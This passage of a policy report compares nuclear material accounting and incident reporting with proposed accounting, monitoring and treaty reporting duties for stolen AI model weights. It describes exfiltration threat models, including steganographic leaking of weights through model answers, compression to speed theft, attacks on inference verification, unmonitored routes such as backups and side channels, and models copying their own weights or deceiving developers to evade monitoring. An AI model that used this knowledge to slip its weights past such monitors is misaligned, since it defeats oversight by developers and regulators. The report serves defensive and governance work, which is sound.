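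The same rule exempts "inventory difference quantities" (*inventory difference* is the American term for MUF). Companies report these differences after a physical inventory. Those with the largest quantities of weapons-usable material must report within 45 days of the inventory's start, and most other plants that must file the report have 60 days. If the NRC then finds a discrepancy in a company's material balance report, the company has 30 days to resolve it.

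Suppose an operator opens a cabinet at 10 a.m. and finds that a 2 kg can of plutonium is missing. The company must notify the NRC by 11 a.m. If an employee instead removes the same amount from the process line a few grams at a time, the loss may not show up until the next inventory. If that inventory starts on 1 March, the report is due on 15 April, 45 days later.

Discrepancies follow a slower procedure because some material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal at a bulk plant, and a one-hour rule for every discrepancy would produce an emergency call after almost every inventory. However, the slower procedure benefits a patient thief. US rules reduce this problem by requiring companies to investigate discrepancies above set thresholds. If the investigation uncovers a theft, the one-hour deadline should apply from that discovery, however long ago the theft took place.

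Some US companies must also give their regulator, the NRC, the information the government needs for its special reports to the IAEA. eCFR's *Special reports* applies mainly to facilities that have been notified that they are subject to IAEA safeguards. These companies must immediately telephone the NRC about a loss above the limit in their licence, or about a change in containment that makes unauthorised removal possible. Companies in the US territories covered by a separate Caribbean safeguards agreement must report a loss of any size, according to FindLaw's *Special reports* (2025).

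American rules on classified information are in one respect a closer parallel to weights than the rules on plutonium. In June 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed that companies report any actual or suspected loss or compromise of classified information within one hour of discovery, followed by a written report within 48 hours. A document that is still in the safe may have been compromised, because a spy could have photographed it, just as weights can be stolen by copying them. If the company later concludes that nothing was lost or compromised, it would have to explain that in writing within 48 hours, so the regulator would also have a record of false alarms.

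The NRC had not finished this rule by September 2026, and a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) that month listed January 2027 as the target. The proposal does not amend the part of the regulations that contains the one-hour rule for nuclear material.

### The voluntary database

The IAEA has also run the Incident and Trafficking Database since 1995. States can use it to report theft, loss, smuggling and the discovery of uncontrolled material, as well as scams in which someone offers harmless material as nuclear. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* page says that states are "encouraged" to report, so reporting to the database is voluntary.

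The figures released in March 2026 cover 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), 730 of them were thefts or attempted thefts, and almost 55% of those happened during authorised transport. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the material is still missing in more than 59% of the transport cases.

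Few of these incidents have anything to do with bombs. An earlier IAEA analysis, covering incidents through 2023, found that 14% involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most of the others involved contaminated scrap or radioactive sources of the kind used in hospitals and industry. Thieves sometimes take a device for its resale or scrap value.

The IAEA sorts incidents by their likely connection with trafficking or malicious use:

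| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents, 1993–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| Unlikely or none | 3,147 | 68% |

The middle row is the most relevant to a theft claim. In about a quarter of cases, the reporting state gave too little information to tell whether the incident was malicious. The share was lower in 2024, when the IAEA (2025) classed 21 of 147 incidents as undetermined and three as probably connected with trafficking or malicious use.

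The annual totals are a poor guide to how much theft occurs. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older events. Nuclear Engineering International attributes a similar jump in 2006 and 2007 to a change in one state's reporting practices. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The other 111 may have had nothing to report or may have chosen not to report.

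Only participating states have full access to the database, while Interpol, the World Customs Organization and the UN's drugs and crime office have limited access. This confidentiality probably makes states more willing to take part. The database shows that governments will share some embarrassing information without a legal duty to, but a state that reports no losses may still have had some.

### Material in military hands

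All these duties weaken or disappear when the material is military. The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* does not apply to material that a state uses or keeps for military purposes, or to a facility containing it. If thieves took plutonium from a weapons store, Article 5 would not require the state to warn its neighbours. The preamble leaves the protection of military material to the state that owns it and expresses the understanding that such material will receive "stringent physical protection".

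The IAEA model leaves a different gap. States that accept it promise not to use their safeguarded material for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, but they can use it for some other military purposes. The usual example is fuel for a submarine's reactor. Paragraph 14 sets out what a state must do before it takes material out of safeguards for such a use:

1. It tells the IAEA about the activity and confirms that this will not break any promise to use the material only peacefully.
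2. It confirms that nobody will use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards are suspended.
3. It agrees with the IAEA on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply, and on reporting arrangements.
4. It keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material.

Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA does not approve the military activity and has no right to classified information about it. Inspectors could therefore know how much enriched uranium a navy had without being able to check that it was all in submarines. The reporting arrangements the state had negotiated would largely determine whether it had to report a loss while the material was in military use.

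Some older agreements were stricter. An IAEA comparison of safeguards agreements describes a type that covers particular facilities or materials and forbids using them to further "any military purpose", which would rule out submarines as well as bombs. Anyone drafting a ban on military adaptation of AI models would have to choose between banning all military uses and banning only weapons, which would still allow many military uses.

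The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states hold the most military nuclear material and have the fewest international duties to report its loss. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, so their agreements cover only what they offer. In its agreement with the IAEA, the UK government (2018) kept the right to remove facilities from the list of those offered, or material from the agreement, for national security reasons. It must notify the IAEA but does not need its permission. In the United States, a theft from a licensed civilian plant outside IAEA safeguards would still require a call to the NRC within an hour, but it would not trigger the special report described above.

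### Diversion by the state and theft from it

The gaps and differences are easier to understand given whom each regime guards against. Accounting rules are designed for cases where the state itself may be the culprit, so it must report to an international body that can send inspectors. Physical protection rules are meant to help a state that has been robbed, so it warns governments that might catch the thief and decides much of what to tell them.

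Accounting and security reporting can work together more easily within a single country. The NRC's *Amendments to Material Control and Accounting Regulations* describes accounting, physical protection and information security as the main parts of one safeguards programme. The regulator receives both a company's inventory and its security reports, so it can compare them. No international body has the same combination of powers. The IAEA may learn of a theft through either treaty, but its power to inspect comes from the safeguards agreement, and other governments have no such power.

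A state that blames thieves for missing plutonium can therefore meet its duty under the Convention by warning the governments concerned, and still have to explain the loss to the IAEA. If the material is under safeguards, the IAEA can ask to see the store, the records and the remaining plutonium to find out whether the missing plutonium was stolen.

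## Can model weights be accounted for when copying removes nothing?

Nuclear accounting works because nuclear material is conserved. Plutonium that a thief has carried off is no longer in the plant, so the balance will come up short if the operator measures well enough. Copying a file takes nothing away. Suppose a company has declared four copies of a model, and a thief copies one of them to a drive and leaves with it. The next day an inspector finds four copies, each with the right hash. The nuclear formula for material unaccounted for (MUF) would give:

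MUF = (4 + 0 − 0) − 4 = 0

When a thief copies all of a model's weights, the developer's inventory still balances. More careful inspection would not help, because the hashes match exactly and there is no measurement error to reduce. A material unaccounted for (MUF) figure of zero is therefore no evidence of whether anyone has copied the weights, whereas a small MUF at a large plutonium plant is at least some evidence that nobody has taken a great deal.

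Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, whereas the worrying discrepancy in a register of model weights is an extra copy. Inspectors can find an extra copy only if it is somewhere they can look, and a thief's copy normally isn't.

### Are weights the wrong thing to count?

*They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a blog post about AI tools that draft reactor licence applications, proposes a way to account for AI systems in operation. Nuclear accounting depends on a few conserved quantities, and the post rejects both weights and test scores as the AI equivalent. For each system, it would instead track a cryptographic identity that persists across restarts, the system's current capabilities, and the earlier systems it came from. The count would change only when someone creates a system, splits one into two, merges two into one, or retires one. The post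 claims that a balance equation and alarm thresholds would follow, but it does not write them out.

This could help a regulator that wants to know which AI agents a company is running. It would help less against theft, because identities and family trees are not conserved either. A system can split in two without using anything up, so the equation could only compare the events operators declared with those monitors observed. A stolen copy running in another country would produce neither kind of event, so the equation would still balance.

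*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that AI capabilities have no equivalent. That seems right, but an agreement on theft has to establish who holds the files and doesn't have to measure what a model can do. Inspectors can count some of the physical things that the files depend on.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for counterparts in AI model development and computing to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. The counterpart to the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear plant itemises its material, is a hardware inventory report. A developer or data-centre operator would confidentially list its chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the feasibility of this report as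 low for now, because no international body has the power to demand it. A public database of news, research papers and company announcements about AI is rated highly feasible, since researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers is rated between the two.

Hardware is a sensible thing to list because a chip that leaves a data centre is no longer there. But a list of chips does not show which weights are on them, so an agreement would need several counts:

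| Thing to count | Nuclear counterpart | Discrepancy that needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, identified by hash | Items | A copy that is not in the register |
| Access to the weights | Ledger entries for individual items | Access that matches no approved job |
| Chips allowed to hold the weights | Items under seal | A missing or altered chip |
| Chip time | Bulk material | Hours of use that the declared work does not explain |
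| Data leaving the site | Bulk material | Data that the model's normal answers do not explain |

### Copies, access and chips

Copies of the weights, access events and chips can be counted one by one, so inspectors can treat them like nuclear fuel assemblies and expect the count to match the records.

A register of copies needs protection against later changes. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) suggest a "model ledger" with a hash for every checkpoint. (LLM inference means running a large language model to produce answers.) The company combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results, and repeats this until one short value represents the whole list. Anyone who has kept that value can tell if somebody alters or removes an entry. The agency could hold it without seeing the list. Whenever a server loads a model, it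 hashes the files and looks up the hashes in the ledger.

This would catch a company that loaded an undeclared checkpoint on a monitored server, but not a thief, who would have no reason to check the ledger before running the weights on their own machines.

Inspectors could also search a site for extra copies, but this is much harder than checking the declared ones. A plutonium diverter had to empty several cans, but an entire set of weights may fit on one drive. If a data centre has 10,000 drives and one of them holds an undeclared copy, the sampling formula for plutonium cans gives, for a 90% chance of finding it:

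n = 10,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1)) = 9,000 drives

The inspectors would also have to recognise the copy, even if somebody had encrypted it or trained the model further.

Access records are more useful against copying, because nobody can copy a file without reading it. A company can log each time a person or program reads the weights or obtains the decryption key, then match each entry to an approved job. An entry that matches no job is like a shipment of nuclear material without paperwork. But a thief using a real employee's credentials may leave an entry that looks routine.

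Controlling the hardware could bring back something close to conservation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights in a few physical locations, such as the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few more, under security that another party can verify. A stricter approach is to tie the weights to particular chips so that a copy anywhere else is useless. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to do this:

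- The company encrypts the weights, and only a protected area inside an approved processor can decrypt them.
- Each chip has a physical fingerprint, and the model runs correctly only on the chip that matches.
- The manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the silicon.

Nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. If usable weights existed only inside approved chips, counting the chips would count the usable copies, and a theft would leave a gap in the inventory, as it does with nuclear material.

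No such system is ready for the largest models. Gekker and colleagues describe a *secure weight module*, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computing inside its casing and accept only a few kinds of request. They suggest it could support verification between states. They expect the complete module to be several years from production, and cite estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop protection against tampering by a state. Someone would have to hold the encryption keys, and a government that held them could decrypt a copy elsewhere. The proposed device runs only finished models, so the weights would exist in ordinary memory during training, before the count of chips began.

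### Chip time and outbound data

Chip time and outbound data are more like nuclear material in powder or liquid form. Inspectors measure a total, subtract what they can explain and expect something to be left over.

For chip time, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose comparing the total hours that chips were active with the hours that declared work would need:

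hours explained = declared operations ÷ (operations per hour at full speed × share of full speed achieved)

Ideally, the declared uses would account for 100% of the total. But inspectors have to estimate what share of full speed the chips achieved, and that estimate introduces the equivalent of measurement error. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high share, so that the declared work accounts for fewer hours and the operator has more left to explain.

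This balance is better at finding large secret training runs than small adaptations. The military adaptation in the first section took about six and a half hours on 64 processors, or 416 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 240,000 chip-hours a day. If inspectors cannot tell whether the chips ran at 40% or 41% of full speed, their estimate for one day is uncertain by about 6,000 chip-hours, or 14 times the adaptation. And a thief would run the stolen model on undeclared chips.

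Outbound data is more promising for detecting the theft itself. Weights are very large, and a thief who steals them over a network has to move nearly all of them across the boundary of the site. A company can block most outbound connections, but it cannot block its customers' answers without closing the service. The balance for those answers would be:

unexplained data = data that left − data that inspectors can reproduce with the declared model

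### Recomputing a model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, worked out how small the unexplained part could be. In their threat model, an attacker fully controls the server that runs the model and can alter every answer it sends. An accomplice poses as a customer and receives the weights in pieces, hidden in normal-looking text by a technique called *steganography*.

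The defence relies on several things that the attacker cannot corrupt. A trusted log records every question and answer, and no answer may leave without a matching question. A separate server does the checking. The attacker cannot predict which answers it will check or manipulate the random numbers used in writing them. The check itself has three steps:

1. The gateway between the model and its customers logs each question and answer, the version of the model, and the *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices.
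2. The checking server takes a random sample of the answers and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Security staff investigate if the differences are larger than honest operation would produce.

The seed makes this possible. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one partly at random. With the same seed, it should pick the same token every time.

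In practice, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round off after each calculation, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). A chip may add numbers in a different order depending on, for example, how many requests it is handling at once. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

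Rinberg and colleagues measured how much a model's answers vary by asking OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. In the resulting tree of answers, about 95% of the points had only one next token and about 5% had two. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own hardware, 99.8% of the points had only one.

These harmless differences correspond to the measurement error in a plutonium balance. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test to check whether numerical noise explains the observed differences or the provider did something other than what it declared. An attacker can hide a leak within the noise, much as a state can hide a diversion of plutonium within MUF.

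Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most hidden information an attacker could send by any method without failing the check. A token can carry no hidden information if it is the only one the checker would accept at that point in the answer, but a choice between two acceptable tokens can carry up to one bit. Adding up these limits gives a ceiling for the whole answer. Without a check, each token could carry about 16 bits.

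The tests covered four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data remained, with a false-positive rate under 1%. An attacker limited to 0.5% of the capacity needs 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200 times as long to send the same amount of hidden data, so the paper gives the slowdown as more than 200 times.

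The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The difference is important because the rate applies to single tokens. If errors were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false flag in 99% of honest 500-token answers, and a 0.01% rate in about 5%. Even at the lower rate, a busy service would produce false flags constantly. Rinberg and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to look further and let each company decide how many should trigger an investigation. A flag may also come from a software bug, so, as with MUF, the cause cannot be determined from the flag alone.

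The check takes relatively little compute. The server can process a finished answer in one pass, which is several times more efficient than writing it token by token, and it needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

### How long would the theft take?

If an attacker could use all the output of a service that sends out 10 GB of answers a day, they could copy out 1 TB (1,000 GB) of model weights in 100 days. A 200-fold slowdown would stretch this to 20,000 days, or about 55 years, and only 50 MB of each day's output would remain unexplained.

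Two later papers make the estimate less comfortable. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could shrink the weights at least 16-fold with little loss of quality. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, tested six models and found a slowdown of 146 to 254 times on ordinary traffic, but only 60 to 118 times against an attacker who actively worked against the check. For the same service, the times would be:

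| Slowdown from the check | 1 TB of weights | Same weights, 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 6 days |
| 200-fold | 20,000 days | 1,250 days |
| 60-fold | 6,000 days | 375 days |

A year is much shorter than 55 years, but it would still give investigators a chance, and the stolen model might be out of date by the time the thief had all of it. Both papers used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so the figures for leading models could be better or worse. Kezins adds that broader schemes for verifying AI computing, which also set a limit on "unexplained information", have the same weakness.

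The amount of traffic matters as much as the quality of the check, and outbound accounting works well only while traffic is small compared with the model. At 10 GB a day, 0.5% of a year's output is about 18 GB, or 2% of one copy of the weights. At 1,000 GB a day, it is 1,825 GB, or nearly two copies. Large reprocessing plants have the same problem with measurement error.

Companies can therefore gain time by limiting how much data leaves. Brown and colleagues cite a proposal to cap uploads at the minimum that customers need. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend outbound limits and note that Anthropic uses them.

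### Adding up evidence over many answers

A patient attacker can keep each answer within the normal range. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this with a test that staff can check after every answer without accumulating false alarms. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

The test begins with a trial period in which the server is known to be honest. The researchers used 125 answers to define what counts as a suspicious mismatch and another 125 to estimate how often honest answers contain one. A mismatch is more suspicious when the two leading tokens had very different scores, because rounding is unlikely to have changed which one ranked first.

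Monitoring then works like a series of fair bets. The score starts at 1. Suppose honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch 5% of the time. At the largest bet the method allows, each such answer multiplies the score by 10.5, and every other answer halves it. For an honest server the average multiplier is:

0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1

An honest server's score therefore has no tendency to grow, but the score does tend to grow if mismatches become more frequent. Three suspicious answers in a row would take it from 1 to about 1,158. The alarm goes off at 200 because a fair game has at most a 1 in 200 chance of multiplying the starting stake by 200, however long it lasts. The researchers allow another 0.5% for a misleading trial period, which brings the total limit on the chance of a false alarm to 1%. When past answers show no excess of mismatches, the method bets nothing and the score stays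 the same. In practice, the method runs seven versions at once, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and averages their scores.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried this on four models. Honest answers differed from the recomputed ones in 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens, depending on the model, and between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one difference. For each model, they then built 1,000 streams of 250 answers by resampling the recorded answers.

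The test flagged every stream from an attacker who could not see the random numbers used to generate the expected tokens, and it took a median of 6 to 14 answers to do so. It never flagged honest traffic. An attacker who could see those numbers was much harder to catch. On two of the models, the test detected at most 1.7% of such streams within 250 answers, even at the fastest rate of leakage tried.

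For comparison, the researchers tested a rule that raised an alarm at the first token rated "dangerous" under the 2025 paper's ratings. It raised false alarms in at least 98% of honest streams and never detected the first kind of attacker. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using their ratings this way, but the result confirms that a single flagged token is a poor basis for an alarm.

The leaks that escaped detection were very slow. On one model, a leak of 0.03 bits per token went undetected. At that rate, a system producing ten gigabytes of text a day, or about 2.5 billion tokens at four bytes each, would take nearly 300 years to leak 1 TB. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slow leaks could still expose smaller secrets, such as a password or an encryption key, because these contain very little data.

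Page's test, the sequential test for nuclear losses described earlier, resets to zero whenever the evidence of a loss falls too low, so it can respond quickly to a loss that begins late. But it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. The newer test limits the chance of ever raising one, which would be valuable to an international agency, since a false alarm could lead it to wrongly accuse a state of losing a model. However, the newer test sets its bets from the average of all past answers, so it would probably be slow to notice a leak that began after months without one. The experiments did not test this case, because the leak was under way from the first answer.

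The trial period is a bigger problem for a treaty than for a company worried about hackers, which has good reason to calibrate the test honestly. A state that planned to take the weights itself would benefit from a noisy server during the trial, because frequent mismatches would then look normal. The agency would have to supervise the calibration and repeat it whenever the hardware or software changed.

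### Routes that nobody is counting

All of this covers one exit, the stream of answers to customers. Rinberg and colleagues list several others:

- **Backups.** A thief can copy an encrypted backup and then needs only the key, which is far too small for a limit on outbound data to stop.
- **Developers' systems.** An employee, or someone using an employee's account, can send a full checkpoint to outside storage with valid credentials.
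- **Physical theft.** The threat model excludes anyone who can carry off a server or a drive.
- **Side channels.** An attacker may be able to signal through something other than the text, such as the timing of answers.

Other kinds of accounting cover some of these gaps. Access logs apply to backups and developers' systems, and approved chips would make a stolen drive much less useful. But every method depends on a trustworthy operator. The 2025 paper assumes that the company wants to catch the thief. If the state ordered the copying, the people who keep the logs and run the checking server may work for the state, so the agency would need to control the logs and the server, or at least be able to verify them.

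None of the counts described here can detect copies made before the declaration. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty with a state's opening inventory, but they can use a reactor's operating history to estimate roughly the most plutonium it could have produced, while a training run puts no limit on the number of copies. A state could copy a model the day before it entered the weights in the register, and from then on every hash would match, every access would correspond to an approved job, and no unexplained data would leave the site.

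## Who must report stolen weights today, and what would a treaty add?

No treaty in force requires states to report the theft of AI model weights. Existing reporting duties apply to the companies that develop the models, which report to a domestic regulator or, in Europe, to an office of the European Commission. As of December 2026, only the EU's and California's duties are in force.

| Where | Status in December 2026 | Loss of weights that a company must report | Usual deadline | Recipient |
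|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force, with details in a voluntary code | Unauthorised access or transfer, including by the model itself | 5 days | The Commission's AI Office |
| California | In force | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or injury | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Starts 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
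| Illinois | Starts 1 January 2028 | "Certain" unauthorised access | 72 hours | The state's emergency agency and attorney general |
| US bill, June 2026 | Proposed | Theft, a credible attempt at theft, or an attempted escape by the model | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce |
| US bill, July 2026 | Proposed | Any unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | 72 hours | An under secretary of commerce |

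### The EU's five-day deadline

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2025 to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect their models against cyberattack. The article sets no deadline in days and does not mention stolen weights.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) gives those details. The Code is voluntary, and companies sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Exfiltration covers any access to the weights by an unauthorised person or by the model itself, so a spy who opened the files without copying them would count.

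The first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company then updates it at least every four weeks. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

The wording leaves a company two ways to argue that an ordinary theft is not reportable. First, the five-day deadline applies when the involvement of a company's model "led to" the breach, but in an ordinary theft the model does not cause the breach. Second, the AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, a disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own. A company whose stolen weights had not yet led to such harm could argue that no serious incident had occurred.

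Both arguments look weak, because the Code expressly names exfiltration by an "unauthorised actor", and there would be little reason to include this if theft did not count. Still, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A commercial model is probably still covered if an army also uses it, but a version made only for the army probably is not.

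### California and New York require an injury

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". Exfiltration of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (Mayer Brown, 2025). The developer must then report it within 15 days of discovering it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

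Suppose a thief copies a model in March and the developer notices the next day. If nobody has been hurt, SB 53 does not require a report. In September the thief uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer must then report the theft once it discovers that its stolen model was used in the attack, when any evidence from the theft is at least six months old.

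California also has a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it does not cover a theft that has just happened.

New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Developers would have had to report an incident if there was evidence that it increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. This rule might have covered leaks like those of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's "Miqu".

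New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), includes the injury requirement from California's law and no longer mentions inadvertent release.

New York's deadline is stricter than California's. Its 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait for its investigators to finish. The report can be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model (Counsel Stack reproduces California's list).

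The New York law requires no injury for one kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer would probably have to report a model that secretly copied its own weights to another server, but would not have to report a theft by a foreign intelligence service that had hurt nobody.

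The law also covers only individuals, companies and other "nongovernmental" organisations, so a military laboratory would not have to report losing its copy of a model. Both New York and California exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

Illinois has passed a similar law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its core requirements as substantially the same as California's and New York's. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists "certain unauthorized access" to weights among the reportable incidents.

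### Two bills in Congress would drop the injury requirement

The United States has no federal rule written for stolen weights. On 25 June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to create one, and his office said the country had no "clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong" (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). Data-breach and investor-disclosure laws may apply to some thefts, but they exist to protect customers and shareholders.

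Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to report unauthorised access, theft, and any attempted theft that had a credible prospect of success. They would also have to report a model that seems to be trying to send its own weights out, and any serious near miss they escaped by luck, for example because the intruder was incompetent. The bill does not expressly exclude military models.

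The second bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a bipartisan group introduced in July. Its definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's but leaves out the words about death and injury, so any unauthorised access to the weights of a covered model would be reportable. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of this kind, and its targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would strengthen protections on stolen weights, although critics of federal pre-emption usually worry that it weakens state protections.

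LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post by a supporter, the bill was introduced only seven weeks after the discussion draft.

China's general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other companies four hours. The rules grade incidents by factors such as disruption, leaked data and financial loss, so a quiet theft of weights might not be serious enough to qualify. China appears to have no public rule specific to weights.

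The American rules and the EU's Code apply only to unauthorised access, so a company has nothing to report if a defence ministry lawfully orders it to hand over a copy of a model. That restriction is sensible in a law against theft, but in an agreement meant to limit military adaptation it would leave out the ministry's copy, which matters most.

### What the treaty proposals leave out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement in 2025. The agreement would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. A party that discovered a training run above the limits would have to report it to the agreement's technical body and stop the run.

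This is a useful precedent because a government would have to report what it found on its own territory even if it was not responsible. But the duty concerns training, and copying a finished model is not training. Adapting the copy might not trigger the duty either, since the adaptation in the first section used about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁴ at which the draft bans training altogether.

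The two 2025 reports on verification cover how inspectors could check that states are keeping their promises. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose holding weights in a few secured places, which would make theft less likely. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose accounting for the time that chips spend working, which could expose a large secret training run. Neither report sets out a duty to tell anyone about weights that are stolen or leaked anyway.

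### A sketch of a treaty duty

The clauses below combine the nuclear rules with the company rules described above. They are not taken from any published draft, and the time periods in them are judgements that negotiators could reasonably change.

1. A state enters in the register every copy of declared weights that it makes or orders, including copies for its armed forces.
2. A state reports to the agency when it, or the company holding the weights, knows or reasonably suspects that someone has copied or gained access to declared weights without permission. It reports even if nobody has come to harm.
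3. If the company finds a copy, a transfer or a missing storage device that it cannot explain within seven days, the state reports it as a suspected theft.
4. The agency receives a first notice within 48 hours of the first suspicion, a full report within 14 days, and an update every four weeks until it closes the case.
5. The company preserves its logs and the affected machines from the first suspicion, and inspectors may examine them on site.
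6. The agency keeps the technical details secret but warns other states about the loss.
7. A state that finds the stolen weights reports them, helps to remove them and does not use them.
8. A report does not reduce a state's responsibility for its own use of the model.

The first clause covers the ministry's lawful order. With the second clause, it means that no copy can legitimately go undeclared. The state must register any copy it made or ordered and report any copy someone else made without permission.

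### Confirmed, suspected and unexplained

"Reasonable belief", the test in New York's law and both federal bills, is a better trigger for reporting than confirmation of a theft. A government that prefers to keep quiet can keep delaying confirmation by asking for more forensic work. Under a reasonable belief test, an outsider can later judge whether the facts known at the time should have been enough to require a report.

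A reporting rule should cover only some attempted thefts, because a leading AI company probably faces attempted break-ins every day and an agency would learn little from hearing about each one. The "credible prospect" test in Moran's bill is a workable way to limit reports. A treaty could apply a similar test by requiring reports only of attempts that reached a system holding the weights or the keys to them.

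Unexplained copies are harder, because the cause may just be a forgotten backup. A week gives the company time to find that backup before the state has to report.

Statistical alarms, such as those from recomputing a model's answers, should have a different rule. The best test described in the previous section has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm each time someone sets it up. If companies ran it on 200 servers and recalibrated it monthly on each server, they could expect up to 24 false alarms a year (200 × 12 × 0.01). A state should list these alarms in a routine quarterly return and report one as a suspected theft only if other evidence supports it. The American nuclear rules make a similar distinction between a missing can and an inventory difference.

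### How fast is fast enough?

The IAEA can base its deadlines on how long a state would need to turn plutonium into a bomb, which is at least a week. Stolen weights are usable almost at once. Over a one-gigabit connection, a thief could copy the 200 GB model from the first section in about 27 minutes. The adaptation described there took another six and a half hours. Even under the shortest realistic deadline, the thief could finish both before the agency received a report.

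A fast report is still useful for other reasons. Companies routinely overwrite logs, and an intruder who still has access can delete them. Other companies may use the same vulnerable software, and the thief may not yet have passed the copy on. These are reasons for setting a deadline of days and accepting an incomplete first notice. Moran's bill directs the Commerce Department to write rules that let developers report before they have all the facts.

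A treaty would also have to speed up the companies. If the state had one day to pass on what it received, and the company had as long as current or proposed rules allow, the agency would hear:

- within 4 days under the New York or FRONTIER Act deadline
- within 6 days under the EU Code's
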